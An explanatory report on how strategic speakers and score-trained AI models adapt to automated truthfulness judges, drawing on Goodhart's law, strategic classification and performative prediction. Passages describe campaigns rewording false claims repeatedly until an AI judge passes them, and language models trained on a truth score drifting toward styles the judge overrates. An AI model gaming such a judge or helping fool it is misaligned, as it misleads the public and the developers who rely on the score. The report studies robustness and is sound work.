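# Strategic speakers and the robustness of automated truthfulness judgments

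## How automated truth ratings work and how speakers can respond to them

Automated fact-checking uses software to rate whether statements are accurate. Older systems were classifiers trained on labelled claims. Most current ones prompt a large language model and let it search the web. Either kind of system, which this report calls a judge, takes in a claim and returns a verdict, which can be a label such as "supported" or "refuted", or a number.

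Politicians and companies care about verdicts, and some choose their words to get favorable ones. AI models can end up doing something similar when developers train them on the score. All of these are strategic speakers. A verdict's informativeness is how much readers can still learn from it about the truth after such speakers have adapted. This can differ a lot from the judge's accuracy on sentences written without a judge in mind.

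People already use AI to judge truthfulness every day. On the social platform X, they reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether it is true, and usually get an answer within seconds. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count by Renault and colleagues of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, and adds 47,899 more from early 2026. Of the questioned posts that Grok plainly rated true or false, it rated 51.4 percent true. Only 3.3 percent of the questioned posts carried a Community Note, a crowd-written correction that X displays once raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. AI now writes some of these notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own note-writing system on X for three months, and raters across the political spectrum found its 1,614 notes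 more helpful than human notes.

Professional fact-checkers are more guarded. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) describes how the British charity Full Fact and the Spanish organisation Maldita use language models to find and classify claims across millions of sentences. But according to research summarized in Fengler's *Fact-checking* (2026), fact-checkers use AI to save time and leave the journalistic decisions to people. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, thinks this division of work has already ended. He let an AI agent check 82 photos from X overnight and judged the results far beyond what one person in a thousand could do. Yet since February, Full Fact has put the claims it is checking to several chatbots just before publication, and it keeps finding errors in their answers, especially on breaking news.

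### One claim, step by step

Suppose the mayor of the fictional city of Norvale is running for re-election and says, "Since I took office, violent crime in Norvale has fallen by 40 percent, because we put 500 more officers on the street, and families finally feel safe again." The city did hire 500 officers, but police records show that violent crime fell by 12 percent.

The judge first has to decide whether the statement contains a claim to check. *MultiCW* (2026), a dataset for training claim detectors, counts a claim as check-worthy if it bears on public policy, health, safety or welfare, or if people dispute it. The crime figure clearly qualifies. Grammar also matters. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) labels questions and speech acts "not a factual proposition" and puts predictions in a separate class, so it classifies a promise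 about next year's crime figures differently from a claim about this year's.

The judge next splits the mayor's sentence into four claims: the 40 percent fall, the 500 officers, the causal link between them, and the families' feelings. It would probably drop the last one, since the extraction rules in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) exclude generic opinions and unattributed speculation. The same rules treat "X says Y" as a checkable fact about what X said. If the mayor had quoted the police chief as giving the 40 percent figure, a judge following these rules could mark the statement as supported because the chief said it, whatever the records show.

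Splitting a statement into claims also requires filling in missing context. If the mayor says only that crime is down 40 percent, the system has to infer which crime, where, and since when. Claimify, the extractor introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), puts such context in brackets because inferred content is less reliable than what the speaker said. The less the mayor specifies, the more the rating depends on the system's guesses about what the mayor meant.

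Many automated judges look for evidence by searching for the claim. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models using a pipeline in which the claim is the search query and the title and snippet of the top Google result are the starting evidence. The mayor's wording therefore partly determines which documents will count for or against the mayor. A city press release that repeats the mayor's phrase may rank above the police statistics. Wording also affects whether the judge finds an earlier check of the same claim, which matters because, as Caulfield points out, most fact-checking repeats earlier work.

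Then the model compares the claim with the evidence. If the record shows that crime fell by 12 percent, the model can easily refute "fallen by 40 percent", but it could rate "fallen sharply" as either true or false. The causal claim is harder to judge because the officers did arrive and crime did fall, and a model may wrongly treat those two facts as proof that the officers caused the drop.

Last, the judge combines its findings, and it may first have to merge several documents that disagree about one claim. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) tested a system against seven professional fact-checkers on 174 claims less than a day old. It varied the share of evidence that had to back a claim before the system called it supported. At a threshold of 75 percent, the fact-checkers also supported 88 of every 100 claims that the system called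 supported (a precision of 0.88). A threshold of 25 percent better balanced wrong approvals against missed ones. A majority vote often did worse than a tuned threshold.

The judge must also combine several claims into a rating of the whole statement, and the result depends heavily on the formula. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) treats a statement as a conjunction, so one false claim makes the whole statement false. Other scores report the share of claims that the evidence supports. The mayor's statement is false under the first rule but scores one third under the second, because the evidence supports one of its three checkable claims (the officers). The mayor could raise that score to two thirds by adding three more true sentences about the police budget, without correcting the false figure.

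### What the mayor can do about a bad verdict

The judge has refuted the 40 percent figure, and the mayor has a debate on Thursday. There are five broad options.

| Response | What the mayor says now | Likely verdict | Has the judge made an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "Violent crime has fallen by 12 percent." | Supported | No |
| Retreat | "Violent crime is well down." | Supported, or nothing to check | Usually not |
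| Rewording | "Four in every ten violent crimes are gone." | Refuted, unless the new wording throws the judge off | Only if it passes |
| Misleading truth | "This July had 40 percent fewer robberies than July 2021." | Supported | No, though hearers still come away wrong |
| Silence | Nothing about crime | None | No |

The judge makes a clear mistake in only one row, where a false claim passes after the speaker rewords it. The rewording doesn't change what is claimed, so the verdict should be the same.

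Correction is a success. The mayor changed the statement because of the rating, and the statement is now true. If we treat every change in behaviour as "gaming", we wrongly count this correction as damage.

The misleading July comparison is a harder case. Suppose the number is accurate, but July 2021 saw an unusual wave of robberies. A judge that rates sentences one at a time would correctly rate the comparison as true, and the voter would still believe something false. The fault lies in what the designers chose to have the judge rate, so better evidence retrieval will not fix it unless they also change that choice.

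If the mayor drops a false number, whether by retreating to a vaguer claim or by staying silent, the public hears one less falsehood but also loses a statement it could have held the mayor to. Even a mayor whose 40 percent was accurate has the same reason to go vague if they expect the judge to get it wrong. Researchers have tested in a field study whether politicians under scrutiny correct themselves or go vague.

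### How hard the speaker is trying

In the simplest case, the mayor knows only that someone may check the speech. Anyone can work out, without seeing the judge, that exact figures attract checks. Full Fact even publishes what it looks for, which is major politicians, wide reach and public interest. This isn't enough information for the mayor to find a sentence that one particular system would misjudge. The possibility of a check instead pushes the mayor to change what the speech says, by correcting it, making it vaguer or carefully selecting true facts.

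A campaign team that can query the judge is in a stronger position, because it can submit a draft, read the verdict, revise and resubmit. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10 percent of false claims and a team writes 20 versions of one false claim. If each version had an independent chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. That figure is too high for many claims, because real rewordings are not independent. For example, a judge with the relevant police statistics will refute most of them for the same reason. Repeated attempts still help the team, since it can keep whichever version the judge wrongly passes, so the judge's average error rate understates the team's chance of success. A public bot like Grok allows these attempts at almost no cost.

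AI models trained on the score can also adapt to it. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes a pipeline that splits a model's answers into claims, retrieves evidence and labels each claim as supported or not. Its developers used the pipeline both to build training data from a model's own output and to evaluate the finished models. Sorting training data this way puts fairly mild pressure on a model to score well. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly uses the score itself as the reward, applies much more. Either method can change a model's answers without any intent on the model's part. If the judge systematically overrates a certain style of claim, training makes that style more common, and an evaluation that relies on the same judge may then count the change as an improvement in truthfulness.

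### Goodhart's law

The general problem is much older than language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and all four affect truth ratings.

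*Regressional* Goodhart needs no adaptation at all. Write the measured score M as the true quality G plus random noise. Whoever picks the highest M picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both follow bell curves around zero, with variances σ²(G) and σ²(noise), the best guess of G for a speaker who scores m is

m × σ²(G) / (σ²(G) + σ²(noise)).

The politician at the top of a truthfulness ranking is probably honest, but rating noise has probably raised their score too. When honesty and noise have equal variances, noise accounts on average for half of a score's distance from the mean. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest variant of Goodhart's law to overcome, because anyone who knows the noise distribution can adjust for it.

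*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores produces cases where the usual relationship between the score and the truth no longer holds. Ordinary political speech includes few sentences that someone revised 20 times to improve a judge's rating, so a judge tuned on it may rate such sentences less accurately.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the people running the rating intervene on something that is correlated with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length makes answers longer without making them better. The same could happen with citations. Careful speakers cite sources, so a judge may learn to favour statements that cite them. If the platform then requires everyone to add a link, links no longer distinguish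 careful speakers from others.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, another party with its own goals makes a measure less reliable, often through one of the other mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the speaker already had a conflicting goal, like a mayor who wants votes and treats the verdict as an obstacle, from cases where the incentive itself creates the conflict. They call the second kind a cobra effect, after a possibly legendary British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Training a model on a truthfulness score is an example of the second kind, because the developer creates the incentive to score well.

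El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Pushing the measure further becomes useless under a weak Goodhart's law and harmful under a strong one, and long tails favour the strong one. For truth ratings, this suggests that a judge with many small errors may be more robust than one that is nearly always right but occasionally wildly wrong. Large, rare errors barely change a judge's average score on test claims, but a speaker who searches for them will find them.

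### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. It does not distinguish false positives, which are true claims that the judge flags as false, from false negatives, which are false claims that it fails to flag. (Some papers reverse these terms, treating "supported" as the positive result.) Judges that return a number can also be measured by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen false claim a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

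Even before speakers adapt, accuracy depends heavily on which claims are tested. Wack and Warren cite a figure that only 11 percent of articles by the American fact-checker PolitiFact carry the verdicts True or Mostly True. A judge that answered "not true" to everything would be 89 percent accurate on that archive, but its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. The archive is lopsided because, as *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains, fact-checkers pick claims worth checking and do not sample public speech at random. The human ratings used to score these judges are also inconsistent. When three professionals rated 188 posts for Renault and colleagues, they agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time, and Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues report that, across 16 models, accuracy at the verdict step alone was a poor guide to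 performance on the whole pipeline.

When speakers adapt to a judge, its test accuracy can overstate its reliability even further, and better sampling of ordinary speech cannot fix this. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 claims, half of them true, and is right about 90 percent of the true claims and 90 percent of the false ones. It marks 500 claims as supported, and 450 of those, or 90 percent, are true. If speakers then reword half of the 450 false claims it caught so that they pass, the judge marks 725 claims as supported, and only 62 percent of those are true. A reader without the judge would already know that 50 percent of the claims were true. The judge's accuracy on the original 1,000 sentences is still 90 percent. The size of the shift in this example is invented, but tests on reworded claims have measured real losses in accuracy.

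If those 225 speakers had corrected their claims instead, about 93 percent of the claims marked as supported would be true. The verdict would still give readers less information than it did at the start, because 72.5 percent of all claims would now be true and readers would have less uncertainty to resolve. If everyone corrected every false claim, the verdict would carry no information, but that would not matter, because low informativeness is a problem only when false claims remain.

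Readers, meanwhile, do not allow for these problems. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 Americans in all. Participants rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot with web search about each one, and rated it again. The bots had been given a left or a right slant, which made little difference. They were right about 80 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the slant and the type of headline. When a bot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust rose by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second. When it wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points, about as much as it rose after a correct answer.

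False headlines that a bot wrongly called true gained 0.45 and 0.27 points. These errors were not random (the bots presumably misjudged the harder headlines), and the ratings came straight after the conversation, so the lasting effect is unknown. Still, a speaker whose false claim is judged true avoids a warning and also seems to benefit from the verdict itself, which makes people trust the claim more.

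## Setting the bar when speakers can adapt: strategic classification

Designers who expect speakers to adapt can make the judge stricter from the start. The right amount depends on how difficult it is for speakers to make a claim look better supported than it is. It can be calculated using strategic classification, the study of classifiers whose subjects can alter their features by spending effort or money. Most of the research concerns loan applicants, students and spammers, so applying it to speech takes some care.

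### The game between judge and speaker

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the problem as a game between two players, here the judge and the speaker:

1. The judge publishes a rule f that passes or fails every possible input.
2. The speaker starts with an input x and may swap it for another input x′ at a cost c(x, x′). For a claim, x covers everything the judge looks at, such as the wording and the cited sources.
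3. The judge applies f to x′. It is right if the result matches the true label of x, the input the speaker started with.

The speaker's best response is the x′ that maximizes the value of passing minus c(x, x′). A speaker whose input already passes does not change it. Any other speaker finds the passing input with the smallest c(x, x′) and switches to it if c(x, x′) is less than the value of passing.

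Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The judge's designers commit first, so they can work out how speakers would respond to each possible rule and choose the rule that is most accurate after the response. Hardt and colleagues call that accuracy the strategic maximum. It can be below 100 percent even if the designers know the true label of every original input, because the judge receives only x′, which can be the same for a true claim and a false one.

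### Why a shifted threshold is enough

Studies have found that children from homes with many books do better at school. Hardt and colleagues point out that a school could not use this fact in admissions for long, since parents would buy an attic full of unread books. Going from 50 books to 100 costs whatever 50 books cost. This is an example of a separable cost, which has one term for where the speaker ends up and another for where the speaker started:

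c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)).

In the simplest case, both terms are the same function, and the cost of a switch is the increase in that function's value, or zero if the value falls.

With separable costs, every speaker who needs to switch does best by choosing the lowest-priced input that passes. Suppose the judge passes an arbitrary set of inputs, and the lowest price among them is 70. Speakers who can reach 70 will pass and the rest will fail, regardless of how the judge treats higher-priced inputs. The judge would get the same results by passing everything priced at 70 or above, so the designers only need to consider thresholds on price. They can try each threshold on labelled examples and keep the best. To admit the same people as before, they raise the threshold by the amount that speakers can climb.

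*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) contains a similar result for judges that add up weighted features, in a model where some changes are real improvements. If changing each feature takes a fixed amount of effort per unit, the best linear rule is the ordinary one with its bar shifted. Each speaker who adapts puts all their effort into whichever feature raises the score most per unit of effort.

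The costs of rewording may not be separable. The cost of a new wording plausibly depends on how far it strays from the speaker's original message, so the lowest-cost way to pass would differ between speakers with different messages. For costs that behave like distances, Hardt and colleagues prove that getting very close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always do it unless P = NP, though decent approximations may still exist.

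### A worked example

We assume that each claim has a level of evidential support between 0 and 1 and is true if that level is at least 0.6. A speaker gains 1 unit of utility if a claim passes and loses 5d units by raising its apparent support by d. A speaker who would exactly break even still raises the support. To calculate percentages, we also assume that claims are spread evenly along the scale, so 40 percent are true.

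If nobody adapted, a bar at 0.6 would separate true claims from false ones perfectly. But speakers will raise a claim's score by up to 0.2 to pass, since 5 × 0.2 = 1, so every claim that starts at 0.4 or higher passes. A third of the claims that pass are false.

A bar at 0.8 restores perfect sorting, because the weakest true claim, with support of 0.6, can just reach it and no false claim can. But the speaker making that weakest claim gives up 1 to gain 1, and so is no better off than if the claim had failed.

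In general, speakers will raise apparent support by at most the value of passing divided by the cost of raising it by one unit, so the bar has to go up by that amount.

| Cost of raising support by d | Largest increase a speaker will buy | Bar needed for perfect sorting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5d | 0.2 | 0.8 | Perfect sorting; true claims pay 0.25 on average |
| 2.5d | 0.4 | 1.0 | Perfect sorting; true claims pay 0.5 on average |
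| 2d | 0.5 | 1.1, which is off the scale | With the bar at 1.0, a fifth of passing claims are false |
| 1d | 1.0 | 1.6, which is off the scale | Every claim can pass, so the verdict carries no information |

When the cost falls from 5d to 2.5d, readers lose no information as long as the designers raise the bar. Honest speakers bear the whole loss, and their average cost doubles even though each unit of apparent support costs less. Readers start to lose information only after the bar reaches the top of the scale.

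Higher stakes have the same effect as lower costs. In the last week of a campaign, passing might be worth 2 to the mayor of Norvale, who would then climb as far at a cost of 5d as other speakers do at 2.5d. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) lets each subject value passing differently, and lets some prefer to fail. It shows that with separable costs, designers still need few labelled examples to find a nearly optimal rule. But that rule may not be very good, because if some speakers can climb 0.2 and others 0.4, no single bar sorts everyone's claims correctly.

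### What cheap rewriting changes

Language models matter here mainly because they lower the cost term. A model that can reword a claim and find a plausible citation in seconds can make a verdict less informative, even if the judge doesn't change and speakers become no more dishonest.

Some of the best evidence on this comes from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied written applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Before language models, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. The paper also simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. In the simulation,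 employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform after it introduced a one-click cover-letter writer in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent, and the drop began within the first month. Employers turned to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22 percent. The researchers found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. Employers seem to have coped by relying on a signal that is harder to fake, and the designers of a judge could do the same.

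The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to fact-checking. A tailored cover letter was informative because it took effort to write, but much of the evidence for a claim lies outside the text. If the judge checks the mayor's figure against police records, better prose shouldn't help the mayor. The hiring results are most relevant to judges that rely heavily on how a claim reads.

The worked example leaves out an advantage that true claims may have: they may take less effort to support, since a speaker with an accurate figure can usually link to the real source. Applications were informative in Galdin and Silbert's model for a similar reason, because able workers could write good ones with less effort. Suppose raising support by d takes effort worth 2.5d for a true claim and 5d for a false one. A bar at 0.8 then separates true claims from false ones perfectly, and even the weakest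 true claim can reach it with effort worth only half of its gain. Easy rewriting therefore does the most damage where it helps false claims more than true ones and removes this advantage.

### Who pays for a higher bar

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that people who deserve to pass must incur to do so. In the worked example at 5d, raising the bar from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the burden from 0 to 0.25. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, if a rule is more accurate after people adapt than the rule that would be best if nobody adapted, it also imposes a higher burden.

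Designers can also set the bar between the two extremes. A bar at 0.7 halves the number of false claims that pass, with a burden of only about 0.06. Blocking the remaining false claims quadruples that burden, so 0.7 might well be the better choice for a judge that labels millions of casual posts.

The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose a volunteer campaign without research staff pays 10d for what costs a professional campaign 5d. With the bar at 0.8, all of the professionals' true claims can pass, but the quarter of the volunteers' true claims with support below 0.7 fail. Milli and colleagues prove that when one group has higher costs, or when its deserving members start with weaker features, a more accurate rule tends to widen the gap between groups. They illustrate the second case with 301,536 real American credit scores and an assumed cost of raising them. Black borrowers who repaid their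 loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher threshold put a larger burden on them.

All of this assumes that honest speakers will make the effort to clear the bar. Some won't realize they need to, and others will think the truth should be enough. If no honest speaker adapts, a bar at 0.8 rejects half of all true claims. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-defense and traces it to known biases, such as weighing losses more heavily than equal gains. The same biases can produce under-defense, in which people change more than a rational person would. I worry more about over-defense in fact-checking, because the speakers who study the judge most closely are likely to be those with something to hide.

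### Gaming and improvement

So far, the model has treated every change a speaker makes as a disguise. It scores the judge against the original claim, so if the mayor replaces 40 percent with the correct 12 percent and passes, the pass counts as an error. For speech, it should count as a correct judgment, because the revised claim is true.

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can lead people to make the changes its designers want. In their main example, a teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. A student can raise both scores by studying, or raise just one by cheating on the test or looking up the homework answers.

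An example with invented numbers shows how the weights matter. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, and an hour of either shortcut adds 3 points to one score. If the grade depends only on the test, an hour of cheating raises it more than an hour of studying. If the two scores count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5, so the student studies. But if each shortcut added 5 points, no weighting would make studying the better choice, because half an hour on each shortcut would add 2.5 points to both scores.

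Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this is the general pattern. A rule can induce the desired effort unless people could get better features by shifting that effort into other actions. If any rule that rewards higher features can induce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. For a judge, this favours combining checks that an accurate statement passes together but a dishonest speaker would have to defeat separately, such as agreement with official records and with independent reporting.

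Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use cause and effect to distinguish gaming from improvement. A change that alters the prediction is gaming if it leaves the true label unchanged, and improvement if it also makes the true label better. Their example is a company that favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects. The policy encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers simply tend to contribute more, applicants can raise their contributions without gaining any skill.

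A speaker can change a claim's tone, length, technical vocabulary and links while the claim stays false. But once the place, period and type of crime are fixed, the mayor can make the stated figure match what happened only by making the claim true. A judge should ideally rely on this match, but it can observe the match only through the evidence it finds. If that evidence includes the mayor's own press releases, the mayor can improve the apparent match while the claim stays false. Police records are safer if the mayor has no influence over them.

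Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is, in general, as hard as discovering which features cause the outcome. Designing such rules is easier for fact-checking than for hiring because it is clear what makes a claim true. It is harder to get evidence that the speaker doesn't control. Miller and colleagues also show that a rule based on a non-causal feature can encourage improvement if the easiest way to change that feature involves changing a causal one. A requirement to cite a source could work like this if the mayor's staff find the correct figure while looking for a link.

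When a judge does rely on causal features, highly motivated speakers can become less of a problem. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove that a rule using only such features can reach zero error once people are willing to make large enough changes, and that the error stays at zero if they become even more motivated. The rule is deliberately demanding, which pushes people in borderline cases to really improve. The proof assumes that everyone in the uncertain region can improve enough to remove the doubt. Góis, Hegde and colleagues, whose experiments used synthetic data, also find that people can be better off in the long run under such a rule, whereas Milli and colleagues, who leave out improvement, find only a burden.

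Speakers can nearly always meet the requirement by correcting their claims, as the mayor could by saying 12 percent instead of 40. But 12 percent may win fewer votes, and the model doesn't include that loss. A mayor who would lose too many votes by giving the correct figure might make a vague claim instead.

### Do the assumptions hold for speech?

To calculate the bar, designers need to know how hard it is for speakers to adapt. Hardt and colleagues tested how much a bad estimate matters, using 7,076 posts from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. They roughly estimated how hard it would be for spammers to change each of 15 features (making a post longer was easy, while removing a web address was hard because the spam would lose its purpose). They then calculated how spammers would respond if those estimates were wrong. Their rule still beat a standard classifier, even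 with sizeable errors in the estimates and only a small amount of gaming, but they did not test it against the responses of real spammers.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) prove a much less reassuring result in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*. For any error in the assumed relative costs of changing different features, however small, there is some population on which a rule that looks perfect under the assumed costs does no better than chance under the true ones. This is a worst case, built around the particular error, so it doesn't contradict the spam result. But it means that a good guess about costs doesn't guarantee accuracy better than chance without further knowledge of the population.

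Their remedy is to list the plausible costs and choose the rule whose worst result across the list is best. In the worked example, suppose the designers know only that the cost is either 5d or 2.5d. A bar at 0.8 makes no errors if the cost is 5d but misjudges 20 percent of claims if it is 2.5d. A bar at 1.0 misjudges 20 percent if the cost is 5d and none if it is 2.5d. A bar at 0.9 misjudges 10 percent either way, rejecting some true claims if the cost is 5d and accepting some false ones if it is 2.5d.

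The cost may also depend on the rule itself. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) uses the example of university admissions, where the range of possible costs of raising a test score or adding extracurriculars changes with the university's weights. A judge that rewarded citations could similarly change speakers' costs if it created a market for cheap, citable reports.

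Speakers need to know the rule they are adapting to. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) explains that earlier work usually assumes that the decision-maker reveals the classifier and that people respond to it perfectly, although real decision-makers may keep it secret. A prompted language model fits neither case exactly, because even if its developers published the prompt and the weights, a speaker couldn't easily tell from them which claims would pass. Speakers can learn a good deal by submitting drafts, but they will probably miss some of the easiest ways to pass.

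The last assumption is that the true label stays fixed, which *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) calls one of the field's key assumptions. It makes sense for spam because, as Chen, Liu and Podimata note in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (2020), a spammer gains nothing from turning the message into a genuine one. It also holds by definition for rewording, but someone has to check that the new wording asserts the same thing.

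*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) reports such a check on 690 claims that a language model had rewritten to be more persuasive. A trained annotator compared each one with the evidence for the original claim. Among the claims that did not keep their label, fewer than 1.5 percent had flipped between true and false. For the rest, the evidence no longer settled whether the claim was true. A model with only two labels has no correct label for these claims, even though making a claim impossible to check may be the speaker's goal.

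### Calculated responses and language-model advice

Many speakers will ask a language model what to change instead of calculating a best response. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) compared the two approaches in five simulated settings, none of which involved speech. In each setting, 1,000 simulated people tried to raise their scores under a decision rule. The calculated response used information about the rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 didn't see the rule and advised each person on how to divide effort among features such as education and income. The table gives the average increase in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

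| Setting | Calculated response | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theoretical model may be a reasonable stand-in for people who follow such advice. The averages support this in most settings, but the advice varied more than the model's calculated responses and usually spread effort more evenly. In the hiring setting, the calculated response put nearly all the effort into computer skills, while GPT-5's advice also put a fair amount into education.

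Loan approval is the clear exception and probably the most relevant setting for a judge with exploitable weaknesses. The calculated response allocated most of the effort to the number of real-estate loans, which raised the score but had no effect on repayment in the simulation. GPT-5 ignored that feature almost entirely and recommended sensible-sounding steps such as reducing debt, which barely changed the score. Whether its advice made applicants more creditworthy depended on the method used to simulate repayment. The average change was −0.002 with a simple formula and +0.092 with a neural network.

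A campaign that can query the judge has information these advisers lacked, and could find the equivalent of the real-estate loans by trial and error. Someone who just asks a chatbot to make a claim more credible is more likely to get generally sensible advice, which may include correcting the number.

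## Retraining the judge and limiting the weight of its verdict

Strategic classification covers a single round, but a judge in daily use is used over many rounds. When its accuracy slips, the usual remedy is to collect recent claims, pay people to label them and retrain the judge.

Retraining the judge on claims that speakers have already adapted to it can undo a good rule. In the worked example with a cost of 5d, a bar at 0.8 sorted every claim correctly. After speakers adapt to that bar, the true claims that started between 0.6 and 0.8 are all at exactly 0.8, while the false claims stay below 0.6. Any bar between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore fits the new data perfectly. Some standard training methods would put the bar in the middle of that gap, at 0.7, and false claims would begin to pass again.

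### Judges that change the speech they rate

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of models that change the data they are later tested on. In their notation, θ stands for all of a model's adjustable settings. For each θ there is a distribution D(θ), which for a truth judge is the mix of claims, with their true labels, that speakers produce while judge θ is in use. The rule that assigns a D(θ) to every θ is the distribution map. If ℓ(z; θ) is the judge's loss on a single claim z, meaning the size of its error, then the performative risk is

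PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over the claims z in D(θ).

The judge's settings appear twice in this formula because they affect both how the judge rates a claim and which claims it receives. Ordinary training accounts only for the first effect.

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction in which speakers change their features and the true labels stay the same. A distribution map can also cover a mayor who corrects the number or says nothing. But performative risk counts errors only on the claims that speakers still make. A judge harsh enough to stop politicians from saying anything checkable would therefore have a performative risk near zero, although the public would learn very little from it.

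Perdomo and colleagues call the usual remedy repeated risk minimization. The designers deploy a judge, wait for speakers to respond, find the settings with the lowest average loss on the new claims, deploy those, and repeat. If this process settles, it reaches a stable point, which is a judge that is already the best fit to the speech it provokes. An optimal point is a judge with the lowest performative risk. A stable judge may not be optimal. It does better than any alternative on its own D(θ), but an alternative would have provoked different speech and might have had a lower average loss on it.

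A stable judge is much easier to recognize than an optimal one. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, designers can check whether a judge is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. To check whether it is optimal, they would need to know how speakers would respond to every other judge.

Sometimes no stable point exists. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples also applies to speech. Suppose the judge assigns a single probability of truth to every claim that cites an official report. If that probability is at least one half, bluffers benefit from citing reports, and in this extreme case every such claim is false. If it is below one half, bluffers stop citing reports and every such claim is true. A judge set to 0 therefore receives only true claims and retrains to 1. It then receives only false claims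 and retrains to 0, and the cycle never ends. Each version has a squared error of 1 on the claims it induces, while a judge left at one half would have a squared error of only 0.25.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The three symbols describe the speakers, the loss and the training data:

| Symbol | Mathematical meaning | Meaning for a truth judge |
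|---|---|---|
| ε, the sensitivity | Moving the settings by a distance d moves the distribution of data by at most εd | How much speakers change what they say when the judge changes a little |
| β, the smoothness | The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the settings | How much a slightly different claim alters the adjustment that training makes |
| γ, the strong convexity | The loss curves upward at least this steeply in every direction | How firmly the labelled claims pin down one best judge |

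The proof compares two possible starting judges and shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. With ε = 0.25, β = 2 and γ = 1, each round at least halves the distance, so less than a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds. If speakers become three times as responsive, the factor rises to 1.5 and the guarantee no longer holds. Retraining can also fail to settle if any one part of the condition is dropped. For example, Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with a convex but not strongly convex loss in which the model alternates between two extremes forever, however weakly the data respond to it.

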